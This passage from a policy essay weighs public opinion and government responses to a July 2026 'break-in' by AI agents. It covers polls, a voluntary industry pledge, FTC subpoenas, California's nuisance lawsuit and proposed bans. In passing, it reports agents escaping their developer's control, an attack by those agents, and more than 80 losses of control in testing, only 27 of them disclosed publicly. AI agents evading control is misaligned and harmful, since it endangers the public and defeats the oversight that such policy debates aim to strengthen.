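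Many Americans already wanted caution before the break-in. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. Polls from 2026 include Quinnipiac's March survey, reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026); a May survey, described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026); and a June survey on regulation, in *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, a think tank that favours AI safety rules.

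| Opinion | Before the break-in | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (Tech Newsday, May 2026) | 64% (Labow, September 2026) |
| Companies should go slowly, or stop | 77% (Axios, May 2025) | 77% (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Bloomberg, March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |
| Safety checks should be compulsory | 65% (AIPI, June 2026) | 86% (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |

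Only the question about harm in daily life came from the same pollster both times. The apparent rise in support for compulsory checks could come from differences in wording. AIPI asked voters to choose between required and voluntary government review, and 22% chose voluntary, while Quinnipiac asked only whether people supported or opposed independent standards.

If an availability cascade had followed the July break-in, opinion should have moved sharply towards caution. These figures show no such movement, although a cascade could have occurred before any of these surveys. The incidents probably changed the agenda more than they changed opinion, as Birkland's work would suggest. The companies' own warnings seem to have reached many people. According to Lange, 69% said they had kept up with reports that leading developers wanted to slow down.

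### What governments did

On 29 September, President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to regulate themselves. According to Claims Journal, they promised third-party safety assessments and stricter internal controls instead of new federal rules. Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage.

Maor's categories help show that a critic of this agreement would need to know how serious the danger is and why officials responded as they did. If officials underestimated the danger and made only a superficial change, he would call it symbolic underreaction. If they understood the danger but felt that competition with China left them no choice, he would call it forced underreaction. If the danger is small, voluntary measures may be enough. Critics and defenders can therefore disagree about whether the agreement is an underreaction even when they agree on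 what it says.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used its existing powers. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, it is better placed to examine whether a company exaggerated or concealed an incident than to decide how the company should contain its agents.

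YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026) describes a lawsuit that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI's failure to contain its agents created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the community at large. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which attributes it to negligence. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but had reported only 27 cases publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

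Bonta argues that OpenAI lost control of its agents through carelessness. He wants civil penalties, repayment of money and a court order to end the nuisance. Most Americans would probably not object to a state acting on its own. AIPI found in June that only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them act until Congress passed federal rules.

Members of Congress proposed much more than they passed. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban AI that far exceeds human abilities, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason in November, argues that the bill's definitions cover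 existing products. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something between the voluntary agreement and a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage.

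Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. Many candidates from both parties had campaigned against the expansion of AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that the issue had decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly and those favouring safety rules had done well, which counts against the idea that organised opposition always wins. A strong federal law became more likely, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

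### The case that the response is too strong

The July break-in injured nobody, and the agents took little of what they could have. OpenAI then rebuilt its defences and faced a lawsuit, several state investigations and inquiries in Washington. Critics can reasonably ask what so many overlapping inquiries add, especially if companies respond by telling lawyers what they would otherwise have told the public.

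A broad ban would be expensive. In the worked example, removing a 5% risk of $100 billion in harm would be worth $5 billion a year. Bloomberg reported in March that four technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in total as they deployed AI, which suggests that investors expect benefits far larger than $5 billion. Supporters of the ban would answer that $100 billion badly understates the harm, because they fear the loss of human control over the future. Critics who object to the cost therefore need to challenge that fear as well as the probability that supporters attach to it.

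Sacks's charge has a sound economic basis. If safety tests cost every developer $10 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Large companies can therefore benefit from rules that also cost them money. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier AI companies, and the waiting period would restrict Anthropic more than a small firm without a frontier model. The charge would be much stronger if lawmakers applied the same tests to small developers, so it is a good reason to check the thresholds in a bill. It doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary, since a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still protect the public.

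### The case that the response is too weak

Five months after the break-in, the main federal response was the companies' promise to police themselves. People who distrust those companies have little reason to rely on that promise. In AIPI's survey, voters preferred required review to voluntary review by about three to one. State reporting laws have gaps, and OpenAI's public count of its incidents was about a third of the number it gave California.

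The financial threat to OpenAI may also be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count many more violations, though. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents would matter more than the money. But a lawsuit mostly addresses what one company has already done, and it may take years.

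Voluntary restraint has achieved little so far. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other companies and much of Anthropic's own research would continue. If the estimate is right, slowing the field much would require a rule that also binds Anthropic's competitors.

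The evidence that governments have done too little is stronger for some measures than for others. Inspecting test environments and reporting incidents promptly would cost little compared with building the models, and both would be useful whether the July break-in was a loss of control, negligence or an ordinary fault. A government could justify them even if disaster is unlikely. It could justify a general ban only if disaster were likely or the harm would far exceed $100 billion, and the break-in is weak evidence for either.

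Doing too little now could also lead governments to overreact later. AIPI found that 57% of voters supported banning data centres in their area, but only 38% did when the survey offered AI standards as an alternative. Some of those voters apparently wanted to restrain AI companies by any available means, but a local data centre ban would not stop an agent that has already reached the internet.
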